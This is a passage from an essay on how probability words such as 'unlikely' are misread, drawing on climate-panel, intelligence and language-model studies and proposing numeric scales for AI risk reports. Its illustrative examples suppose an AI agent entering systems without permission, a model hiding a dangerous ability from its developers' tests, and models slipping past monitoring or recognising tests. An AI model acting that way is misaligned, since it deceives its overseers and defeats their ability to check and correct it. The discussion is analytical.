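The quiz-takers were volunteers, mostly British or American and highly educated, so the general public may disagree more. They also liked round numbers, and over half of their answers were multiples of 10. Someone who thinks of "almost no chance" as one in a million may have written 1%, so the table may understate disagreement about the words for the lowest probabilities. The quiz did not include "low" or "very low", the labels Anthropic uses for its overall ratings.

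Ordinary words also can't distinguish between the small probabilities that matter for catastrophes. Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to 0 or 100%, and that negating a word gives a probability about half as far from 0 as the original is from 100%. If "likely" means 70%, then "very likely" means about 85%, "unlikely" about 15% and "very unlikely" about 7.5%. At that rate, a writer would need about ten more "verys" to reach 0.01%. Since nobody writes that way, a reader who sees "very unlikely" cannot tell whether the writer means 5% or something hundreds of times smaller.

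### Readers who had the official ranges

The UN climate panel defines its probability words in a lexicon published with its reports, so researchers can check whether readers understand the words as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. According to one sentence, it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain or snow would keep becoming more frequent. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

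One group of 65 readers had no guidance, while another group of 67 saw the lexicon and could reopen it at any time. The researchers checked whether each reader's range for a term, averaged over the sentences that used it, fell inside the official range.

| Term and official range | Fully inside, no lexicon | Fully inside, with lexicon | Partly inside, with lexicon | Fully outside, with lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
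| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% | 70% | 13% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 8% | 40% | 52% |

Across these four terms, the lexicon raised the share of readers' ranges that fell fully inside the official limits from 6% to 13.5%. That test is strict, since a reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 90% would fail it despite understanding the word fairly well. The last column is more troubling because it shows that half of the readers who had the lexicon thought "very unlikely" could not mean anything as low as 10%.

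Best estimates that missed the official range were always too close to 50%. Some of this is unavoidable, because an estimate for "very unlikely" can miss the range of 0 to 10% only by being too high, so random errors raise the average. But random error can hardly explain why so many readers put even their lowest value above 10%. Double negatives don't seem to be the cause either. Two of the three sentences that used "unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "unlikely that there has not been significant" warming, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

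*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages. Nearly 11,000 people gave valid responses to eight IPCC sentences, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, and every sample read the sentences as less extreme than intended. Everyone had access to the official ranges, either in a separate table or next to each term, and readings were closer to the official meaning when the range was next to the term. *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readings were much further from the official meanings and varied more.

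The lexicon may help so little partly because it conflicts with normal usage. Budescu reports that the panel's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower and more extreme than what people usually mean by these words. Readers who follow the lexicon therefore have to suppress the usual meaning each time they read one of them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived a lexicon from people's own usage and found that it conveyed the meaning better than the panel's.

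Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a climate panel summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the panel's probability terms. He said policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and nobody had raised a serious objection. Policymakers who work with these reports may well understand the terms better than the public does. But a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because people who misread a word usually don't know it. For example, Kent's board had no objections to "serious possibility" until somebody asked for a number.

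The probability words in Anthropic's August report seem to have no official ranges, so its readers are worse off than these climate readers. Without them, researchers also couldn't measure how many readers misunderstood the words.

### What readers already believe about the event

The same person may read the same word differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Wallsten and colleagues, who found that people read an expression as a higher probability when the event had a higher base rate, or usual frequency. For example, people would probably take "likely" to mean a higher chance of snow in January than in October.

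Readers can sensibly use an event's base rate to interpret a probability word. If "unlikely" is officially defined as 0 to 33%, a reader who knows that the event is very rare can reasonably choose a figure near the bottom of that range. But this requires a good idea of the base rate, and new AI behaviors may not have an established one.

Suppose a company writes that its office agent is "unlikely" to enter a system without permission this year. A business owner who has followed the news about Anthropic's break-ins might read this as 20%, while another who thinks of the agent as a better spell-checker might read it as 0.1%, because each interprets the word to fit an existing belief. If the company's own estimate is 5%, both owners are badly wrong, and neither has a reason to notice. These figures are invented, and none of the studies described here tested AI base rates. If the effect does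 carry over to AI, probability words will be least helpful to readers whose beliefs are most mistaken.

### The severity effect

Weber and Hilton found in 1990 that, once base rates were controlled, people also read an expression as a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. Controlling for base rates matters because grave illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones, and people read the same expression as a lower probability when the illness is rarer. Without that control, the effect of rarity could hide the effect of severity.

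In 2006, Bonnefon and Villejoubert found that people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. They proposed that politeness explains the difference. A doctor who thinks a patient will probably go deaf may say "possibly" to soften the news, and a patient who suspects this will adjust the chance upward. Insomnia calls for less tact, so the patient adjusts less. The suspicion has some basis, since Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that speakers do hedge more when the consequences are serious. Harris and Corner found the severity effect again in 2011.

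Politeness may not be the only reason people choose a higher figure. They might also do so because underestimating a severe danger does more harm than overestimating it. Readers may sometimes adjust downward instead. Budescu and colleagues discuss 2003 work by Patt and Schrag, who also found that readings vary with severity but speculated that the public might therefore underestimate the climate panel's probabilities. That could happen if readers expect people who warn of disasters to exaggerate.

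For AI, the severity effect would lead readers to infer a higher probability from "a catastrophe is unlikely" than from "a billing error is unlikely", even if the assessor used the same numeric range for both. In a table that rates many harms with the same few words, the worst harms would look more probable than the assessor intended. Even a small shift would matter. If the assessor means 0.1% and the reader adds one percentage point because the harm is severe, the reader's estimate is 1.1%, which is 11 times what the assessor meant.

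This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested statements about AI. The net effect is also hard to predict. A reader who suspects an AI company of playing down its product's dangers may adjust the company's "unlikely" upward and a campaigner's "likely" downward. Someone who thinks of an AI catastrophe as science fiction may read "unlikely" as practically zero, because the base-rate effect outweighs the severity effect. So an assessor can't correct for the severity effect by choosing a milder word, which would also mislead anyone who read it literally.

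### Words that point in opposite directions

An assessor who puts the chance of a leak at 5% could write "there is a small chance that the agent will expose customer records" or "it is unlikely that the agent will expose customer records". Psychologists call the first wording positive because it directs attention to the leak, and the second negative because it directs attention to the leak's absence. The reasons that naturally follow also differ. A writer might continue "there is a small chance" with "because some offices keep passwords in shared folders", but would more naturally continue "it is unlikely" with "because most offices lock their passwords away".

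Studies that collect only numerical estimates miss this difference. In Kucharski's quiz, "remote chance" and "highly unlikely" both had a median of 5% and a middle range of 1 to 20%, so a lexicon could list them as synonyms. Yet "there is a remote chance of a catastrophe" sounds like a warning, while "a catastrophe is highly unlikely" sounds reassuring. The climate panel's terms for low probabilities are all negative ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely"), as are those in the headings of Anthropic's August report. A company that follows such a lexicon exactly will therefore tend to sound reassuring about anything with a probability below a third.

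Negative words may also be harder to interpret. Petridis and colleagues cite two studies, by Smithson and colleagues (2012) and Wintle and colleagues (2019), in which negative wording made people's numerical readings less precise. Kucharski's quiz shows little sign of this. The standard deviation was 11.3 points for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", but it was slightly smaller for "improbable" than for "probable". Some of the spread may come from slips, such as reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski tries to limit their effect by removing extreme answers.

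Probability words can also mislead readers about the size of an outcome. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found that people tended to associate "certain" with the smallest outcomes in a range and "possible" with the largest, although both ends of the range were improbable. Suppose an assessor writes that a leak of 500 customer records is "possible", meaning 500 as a typical case. Readers may take 500 as the worst case and conclude that a leak of 5,000 is impossible.

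### Language models as readers and writers

People increasingly use language models to draft and summarize documents, including risk reports, so a model may interpret a probability word before any person does. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models ten times each for a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people and almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

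The models differed from people most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. A model summarizing a report that calls a catastrophe "possible" might therefore treat it as an even chance. The models also gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. The gap was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but this difference was only borderline significant, and not significant when the models had to explain their answers.

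If a model uses probability words the same way when writing as when reading, these gaps would lead people to underestimate the probabilities it expresses. For example, when a model writes that a fault is "unlikely", the word would stand for a higher probability than readers assume.

People also treat opposite words less symmetrically than models do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were symmetric, their average percentages would add up to 100. The human averages add up to 85, and the models' to about 96. Changing usage may explain some of that gap, since the human figures date from 1990 or earlier. In Kucharski's quiz, the two averages add up to about 92, closer to the models' total. But "probable" and "improbable" add up to about 85 in the quiz and 84 in the older data, compared with 91 for the models, so changing usage can't be the whole explanation.

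Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use probability words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25, and four models did worse than that, including three small open models. The researchers could not distinguish the results of one of the four, Mistral-7B, from chance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

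These tests presented the words alone. In a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, described by Petridis and colleagues, models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. People did this too, but much less. A model that summarizes a risk report may therefore change the meaning of the report's probability words to fit what the model has learned about AI risk.

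In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how nine models choose probability words rather than how they read them. They gave the models sets of 100 probability estimates, such as a forecasting system might produce for a flood or a case of cancer. For each set, the model had to choose one of the climate panel's seven terms to describe the likelihood and one of seven other terms, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe the prediction's uncertainty. A model scored 1 if it used every term and always matched stronger terms to higher values.

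GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's choices also fitted the official ranges well, with an average error of 8 percentage points from the middle of the range, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models in that check. The models tended to choose words that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 barely did so. We would expect the opposite from the reading test results, because a model that attaches higher numbers to words than people do should choose weaker words for a given number. Most of the nine models were small, and the errors may come more from using words inconsistently than from consistently giving them different meanings than people do.

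No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, although it always gave the same answer to the same input. Most models used moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. This matters for risk reports, which need separate wording for confidence, but the test was hard. When the central estimate was near 50%, the standard deviation of the data ranged only from about 7 points in the vaguest sets to 1.6 in the most precise, so calling them all "somewhat certain" is not absurd. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues instead measured uncertainty by the spread of the data, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

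A model can interpret a probability word as people do and still use it badly in its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models include probability words in their answers to questions, then calculated the probability for each word that best predicted whether the answer was correct. For GPT-4o, an older model, "very likely" corresponded to 36% on a set of science questions, whereas people read it as 85%. "Almost certain" corresponded to 68%, compared with 92% for people.

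These figures describe how often the model was right when it used a word, not how it would define the word. They are also rough. "Likely" came out at exactly 0%, and "can", "very likely" and "reasonable to assume" all got the same value, which suggests the method had few examples of some phrases. Even so, a reader who gave GPT-4o's "very likely" its usual meaning would have trusted those answers far too much.

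## Choosing between words, numbers, ranges and confidence levels

Half of the readers given the climate panel's official ranges still thought "very unlikely" could not mean a probability as low as 10%. Publishing definitions is not enough, but an organization has to start there. The table compares three official lexicons. ODNI sets the lexicon for US intelligence agencies, and Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote the climate panel's. The British one comes from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts.

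| US intelligence | UK intelligence | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
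| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The British probability bands have gaps, so no phrase covers 7% or 52%. The climate scientists' bands overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". The overlap helps a writer who can only set a limit, such as "no more than about a third", but it also lets a writer who knows more choose a weaker phrase without being wrong.

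None of the three scales works for very small probabilities. A 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance are both a "remote chance" on the British scale and both "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate panel's. The American scale starts at 1%, so analysts using it would call the 1% chance "remote" and have no term for the 0.01% chance.

Many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe fall in this region. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study in which skeptics put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. In another study, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The climate panel's scale uses the same phrase for the skeptics' estimate and the superforecasters', although the two differ almost fourfold.

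The British government makes finer distinctions among unlikely events when it plans for emergencies. Its national security risk assessment generally includes an event only if the evidence suggests at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of it in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The analysts' yardstick uses one phrase, "remote chance", for every probability from that threshold up to 5%, a 5,000-fold range.

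### A scale in powers of ten

One answer is a scale whose bands each cover a factor of ten: 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and so on down to 1 in a million or lower. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance are then two bands apart.

Such a scale works best with a severity scale that also goes up in powers of ten. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the deaths it would cause between 100,000 and 1 million. The expected number of deaths is then between 10 (the two lower ends multiplied) and 1,000 (the two upper ends). An accident one band likelier and one band less severe has the same range, so cells along a diagonal of a risk matrix built this way represent roughly equal risks. Because each diagonal covers a hundredfold range, the matrix can still rank two risks in the wrong order if they are on neighboring diagonals, but not if they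 are farther apart.

The bands should have numbers rather than names. In research on how surgeons describe the risks of operations, laypeople could not think of phrases to distinguish ten small probabilities. An organization with an official lexicon could add numbered bands and keep its words, since PHIA already allows other probability language if the analyst explains what it means.

Assessors may be unable to tell whether a catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 or a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening. A company would need about 30,000 independent clean test runs just to get the usual 95% upper confidence limit for a behavior down to 1 in 10,000, and catastrophes don't show up in test runs at all. An assessor who can't choose one probability band can name several. "Somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" is a vague estimate, but unlike "low", it rules out 1%.

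### Lexicons built from ordinary usage

If readers ignore official definitions, an organization can define the words as readers already use them. Ho and colleagues built such a lexicon from the answers of more than 300 Americans, who gave the lowest, highest and best probability each phrase could stand for. The researchers turned each person's three numbers into a curve showing how well each probability fitted the phrase. They then averaged the curves for each phrase and put the border between two phrases where their average curves crossed. To test the result, they checked how often British and Australian readers' best estimates for phrases in climate panel sentences fell inside each lexicon's ranges.

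| | Climate panel's lexicon | Lexicon from American usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% |
| British readers inside the range | 27% | 50% |
| Australian readers inside the range | 25% | 45% |

The result is more impressive because the readers had access to the climate panel's definitions but had never seen the new ones. Wider bands explain only a little of the gain, since the four bands total 100 points in the new lexicon and 87 in the old one.

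In a second test, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted eight phrases. A lexicon built from their ratings matched the judgments of 27 British analysts 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American lexicon and 56% for the British one then in use. The samples are small, but they show that professionals don't necessarily share their own organization's definitions. The number that best fitted "remote chance" averaged 17% for the British analysts and 23% for the Canadians, although individual answers varied widely.

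Ordinary usage is even coarser at the low end than the official lists, which is a problem for AI risk. The lowest band in the lexicon from American usage is 0 to 15%, and under the same lexicon a writer can call an event with a 42% chance "likely". An organization that follows its readers' usage will be understood more often but can make fewer distinctions. Even then, half of the British readers and more than half of the Australians fell outside the ranges.

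### Putting the number in the sentence

A simpler remedy is to print the range next to the word each time, as in "unlikely (10–40%)". This worked for the climate panel's sentences. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, extended the tests to American intelligence terms, showing them to 924 people with the official numbers presented in four ways. Agreement with the official meanings was again highest when the range appeared beside the word. A later re-analysis used a more lenient measure that did not penalize readers for choosing a narrow range inside the official one. Agreement rose overall, but the format's advantage stayed the same.

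None of this shows whether the word is needed at all. In another online experiment, 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would survive or, in other versions, that half would die. Some people saw only a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), some saw the word with NATO's official range (60–90% for "likely", 10–40% for "unlikely"), and some saw only the range. Everyone could look at NATO's list of terms before answering. The table covers the people whose list included the numbers.

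| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Best estimate of exactly 50% | 23% | 6% | 3% |

People who saw the range did better than people who saw only the word, and adding the word to the range made no measurable difference. Among people who saw only the word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, both close to 50%. Some may have answered 50% because "half" was the only quantity in their sentence, but the advantage of the range remained after the researchers excluded everyone who answered about 50%. People who chose to reread NATO's list before interpreting a word did better than those who did not, but still worse than people who had the range in the sentence.

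Three in ten readers missed a range they were shown. Many were probably not paying close attention, since about a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest value or above their own highest. Readers of a real risk report may skim too. The experiment used only two wide ranges near the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show how people would read a small probability such as "1 in 10,000".

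Adding a word to a number can even make the number harder to understand. In a 2016 study of cancer treatment, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf described side effects either with a number alone, such as "up to 1 in 10", or with a word like "common" before the number. People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by much more when the word was included. For small probabilities, using the number alone therefore seems safest.

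A defined probability word is only as precise as its definition. PHIA uses words so that readers don't take a judgment to be more precise than it is, which is a fair worry about a figure like "32%". But a British analyst who writes "unlikely" is claiming a probability of about 25 to 35%, a band only ten percentage points wide. An analyst who thinks the chance is between 10 and 40% has no British term for it and could write the range instead.

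Probability words also suggest what to do. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. An assessor who wants to recommend a release or a delay should do so in a separate sentence, so that readers can dispute it.

Collins and Mandel also found that forecasters who rate an event improbable keep more credibility if they used numbers and the event happens, but gain more if they used words and it doesn't. A company that rates catastrophes as improbable will be right in most years whatever the true risk, so it may benefit from using words even though its readers would learn more from numbers.

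### What a range leaves open

A single number can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that readers may take "5%" to mean at least 5%, at most 5%, about 5% or exactly 5%. A range removes most of this ambiguity and shows how precise the assessor thinks the estimate is. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range, or a full probability distribution, to the climate panel's terms whenever authors have enough information to give one.

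A range such as "0.5% to 2%" could be the spread of answers from a panel, a range that should contain the truth half the time, or the widest range the assessor can imagine. Suppose an assessor's best guess for the share of customers who will have some type of incident is 1%, with 50% confidence that it will be between 0.5% and 2%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the same assessor should be 90% sure of a range from about 0.2% to 5%, and 99% sure of one from 0.07% to 14%. All three ranges describe the same knowledge. A company that wants to look well informed can publish the narrowest, and readers cannot object unless the company says how often such ranges should contain the truth.

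Readers need a best guess as well as a range. If a report gives only "0.1% to 10%", a reader who takes the midpoint will assume about 5%, while one who thinks in powers of ten will assume 1%.

Ranges are harder to interpret for the probability of a one-time event than for a quantity that can later be measured, such as a share of customers. A catastrophe in 2027 will either happen or not, so nobody will ever observe a "true" probability of 0.02%. The range can still have a definite meaning if it describes how far the estimate might move. An assessor could write, "After six more months of testing, there is a 90% chance that our estimate will be between 0.001% and 0.1%." Readers can check that prediction later, and a company's leaders can use it to judge what they would gain by waiting. Today's estimate should be the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. An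 assessor who expects later estimates to be higher on average should raise the estimate now.

### Separate confidence levels

A wide range shows that an assessor is unsure but not why, and confidence levels are meant to help explain the reason. The climate panel's authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. Confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement. The two ratings don't fix the confidence level exactly, so two teams can assign different levels to the same combination. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

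Mastrandrea and colleagues also say which form of statement suits which state of knowledge. The examples in the table apply their rules to AI.

| What the assessor knows | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only | Whether a model hides its abilities |
| Only the direction of an effect | Confidence, if possible | Whether retraining reduces password misuse |
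| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | How often agents break into real systems |
| A range | The probability that the truth is inside it, if possible | The share of customers who will have an incident |
| A probability | The probability, if confidence is high | Whether an agent will pass a familiar test |
| A full distribution | A graph or percentiles | The number of failures in the next 1,000 runs |

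In a climate report, giving a probability without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. By that standard, almost no company could publish a single probability of an AI catastrophe. A company could still give an order of magnitude and state how weak the evidence is.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they analyzed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement that names the remaining source of doubt, its effect and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. That statement is the most useful part, because a reader can do little with a rating of "moderate" on its own.

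American analysts use the same three confidence levels but have never agreed on what they mean. ODNI doesn't define the levels in its directive. According to an NIU paper based on information up to April 2019, every agency gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". NIU asks whether the agencies should improve the guidance, rebuild the system, replace it or leave it alone.

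NIU also questions whether confidence and probability can be fully separated. In its example about two imaginary countries, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical. This seems right for a claim that something unusual will happen, but not for a claim that it won't. An analyst who knows nothing about Sylvania could sensibly say that it almost certainly won't invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. An AI company that reports a tiny risk with low confidence has no such record to rely on, so its doubts about its own argument should raise the probability it reports.

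### How writers confuse the two

IPCC authors mix up confidence and probability. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked them what range of probabilities fitted "likely" and "very unlikely" when each term was paired with high or medium confidence. Their answers varied with the confidence level, although the official range for each term stays the same.

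| Phrase | Authors' ranges that fell inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, the authors gave ranges that were a few points wider, and both ends moved toward 50%. The wider ranges are easy to defend, since weaker evidence usually supports a less precise estimate. The shift toward 50% means the authors treated lower confidence as a change in the probability itself. In earlier interviews, some authors said they used terms for confidence and probability interchangeably.

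When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the climate panel's rules call for no confidence level, but only 12% of those surveyed declined to assign one. The survey was voluntary, people could skip questions, and many participants may have been new to the panel, so experienced authors might do better. But a company's risk team will usually have less practice than those authors. Critics have complained that the distinctions between the panel's scales are unclear, but the panel has not revised its rules since 2010, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of its special reports.

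An AI company can avoid some of this confusion by always giving probability as a number and confidence as a sentence about the evidence. Readers are then less likely to mistake "low" confidence for "low" risk. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried something similar in 1976, with percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment.

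### Belief and plausibility

When an assessor can't defend a single probability or even a range, Lohn proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers don't have to add up to 100%, and the remainder represents ignorance.

Suppose an assessor is judging whether a model could hide a dangerous ability from the company's tests. The assessor might put 0.2 of the weight of evidence on "yes" and 0.5 on "no", and leave 0.3 uncommitted because the relevant experiments don't exist yet (these numbers are invented for illustration).

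Belief = evidence for = 0.2

Plausibility = 1 − evidence against = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Belief is how far the evidence supports the claim, and plausibility is how far the evidence leaves it open. Here belief is 0.2 and plausibility is 0.5, and the gap of 0.3 is the part not committed to either "yes" or "no". If new experiments resolved all of that part to "yes", belief would rise to 0.5, and if they resolved it all to "no", plausibility would fall to 0.2.

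The method fits best when the doubt is about whether a source is reliable. Suppose a monitoring tool flags a transcript as sabotage, and there is an 80% chance that the tool is working properly. If it isn't, the flag is not evidence either way. Belief in sabotage is therefore 0.8. The other 0.2 is not evidence of innocence, so the plausibility of sabotage is 1.

Lohn shows that the same probability can conceal very different views. An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, with 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. Another may have almost none, with 0.001 for and 0.003 against, which is also a ratio of one to three. Belief (the evidence for catastrophe) and plausibility (one minus the evidence against) are both 0.25 for the first expert, but 0.001 and 0.997 for the second. More research could change the second expert's mind completely. The skeptics and the concerned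 experts, whose probabilities differed 250-fold, could mathematically have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it, but this is speculation because nobody asked them.

The proposal has serious problems. The most practical is that a decision maker often needs a single figure, and there is no agreed way to calculate it. Lohn divides the evidence for "yes" by the total evidence committed to either answer, which gives 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%, in the example about hidden abilities. Splitting the uncommitted part evenly between "yes" and "no" gives 35%. For the expert with almost no evidence, Lohn's rule gives 25% and an even split gives 50%.

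Combining experts is just as unsettled. If two independent experts both give 0.2 for, 0.5 against and 0.3 uncommitted, the result depends on how the analyst treats the conflict between one expert's "yes" and the other's "no":

| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule (discards the conflict and rescales the rest) | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Yager's rule (counts the conflict as ignorance) | 0.16 | 0.45 |
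| Logarithmic pooling (for experts who saw the same evidence) | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a software bug caused an incident and gives sabotage a 1% chance, while another is 99% sure that a staff error caused it and also gives sabotage 1%. Sabotage is the only explanation that both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

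Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. They are also harder to check, because a track record can show whether probabilities are well calibrated, but there is no such test for a belief of 0.2, particularly as Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

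Plausibility is easy to misuse, too. It is close to 1 for any danger that nobody has studied, however far-fetched. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high figures might motivate stronger policy, but a regulator who acted on them would spend most on the dangers with the least evidence. A reader who sees "plausibility 50%" will also probably take it as an even chance, although Lohn counts the words' familiarity as an advantage.

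The two questions are worth keeping even if the numbers are not. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the mathematics, agrees that the approach offers a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities as well. A report could give a wide probability range and then list the evidence for, the evidence against and the experiments nobody has done, without weighting any of them.

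### Rewriting "the risk is low"

Suppose a company has written, "The risk that our models cause a catastrophe is low." A full version, with invented numbers and findings, might read as follows.

> We estimate about a 1 in 4,000 chance that during 2027 one of our models, acting against our instructions, will cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If we tested for another six months, our estimate would have a 90% chance of ending up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. We have low confidence in this estimate. No model got past our monitoring in tests, but we designed the tests ourselves, and the models may have recognized them. No event of this kind has ever happened, so we have no past frequency to start from. We would raise the estimate above 1 in 1,000 if we discovered that a model had hidden a dangerous ability from us. We would lower it below 1 in 10,000 if an outside team secretly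 trained 20 models to hide such abilities and our tests exposed all 20.

The estimate is higher than 1 in 10,000, the midpoint of the range in powers of ten. This is because it is an average, and the few bad results that testing might produce affect it more than the many good ones.

The company can still call this risk "low" in a summary, but journalists and busy readers will copy the summary's wording. If the summary has room for only one line, "about 1 in 4,000 during 2027 (plausibly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000)" would keep its meaning much better than "low" when copied.

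## Whether numeric statements lead to better decisions

Suppose a company can pay €50,000 for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a harm costing €1 million. Without the safeguard, the expected cost is €1 million times the probability of the harm, so the safeguard is worth buying if that probability is above 5%. The risk report describes the risk only as "low". One manager takes this to mean 1% and declines the safeguard, while another takes it to mean 10% and buys it. Both calculate correctly, but one makes the wrong decision because "low" doesn't specify whether the probability is above 5%.

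| True probability | Expected cost without safeguard | Cost with safeguard | Better choice | Loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 | Decline | 40 |
| 4% | 40 | 50 | Decline | 10 |
| 6% | 60 | 50 | Buy | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | Buy | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | Buy | 150 |

Misreading a risk does not always lead to a worse decision. If a safeguard is worth buying at either a 10% or a 20% risk, a manager who mistakes a 10% risk for 20% will still be right to buy it.

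A number can help a reader understand an estimate, use it correctly in a calculation, and make a better decision. Researchers have mostly tested understanding, and people read numbers more accurately than words. But a manager may read "10%" correctly and then multiply it wrongly, or calculate correctly and still skip the safeguard because the release is late.

A misread phrase may have affected the US decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favorable. The general who wrote the report said afterwards that they had expected readers to understand "not too good", and in 1977 he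 still regretted that the report had not given the figure. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have stopped the invasion.

### What a rating loses when it becomes a word

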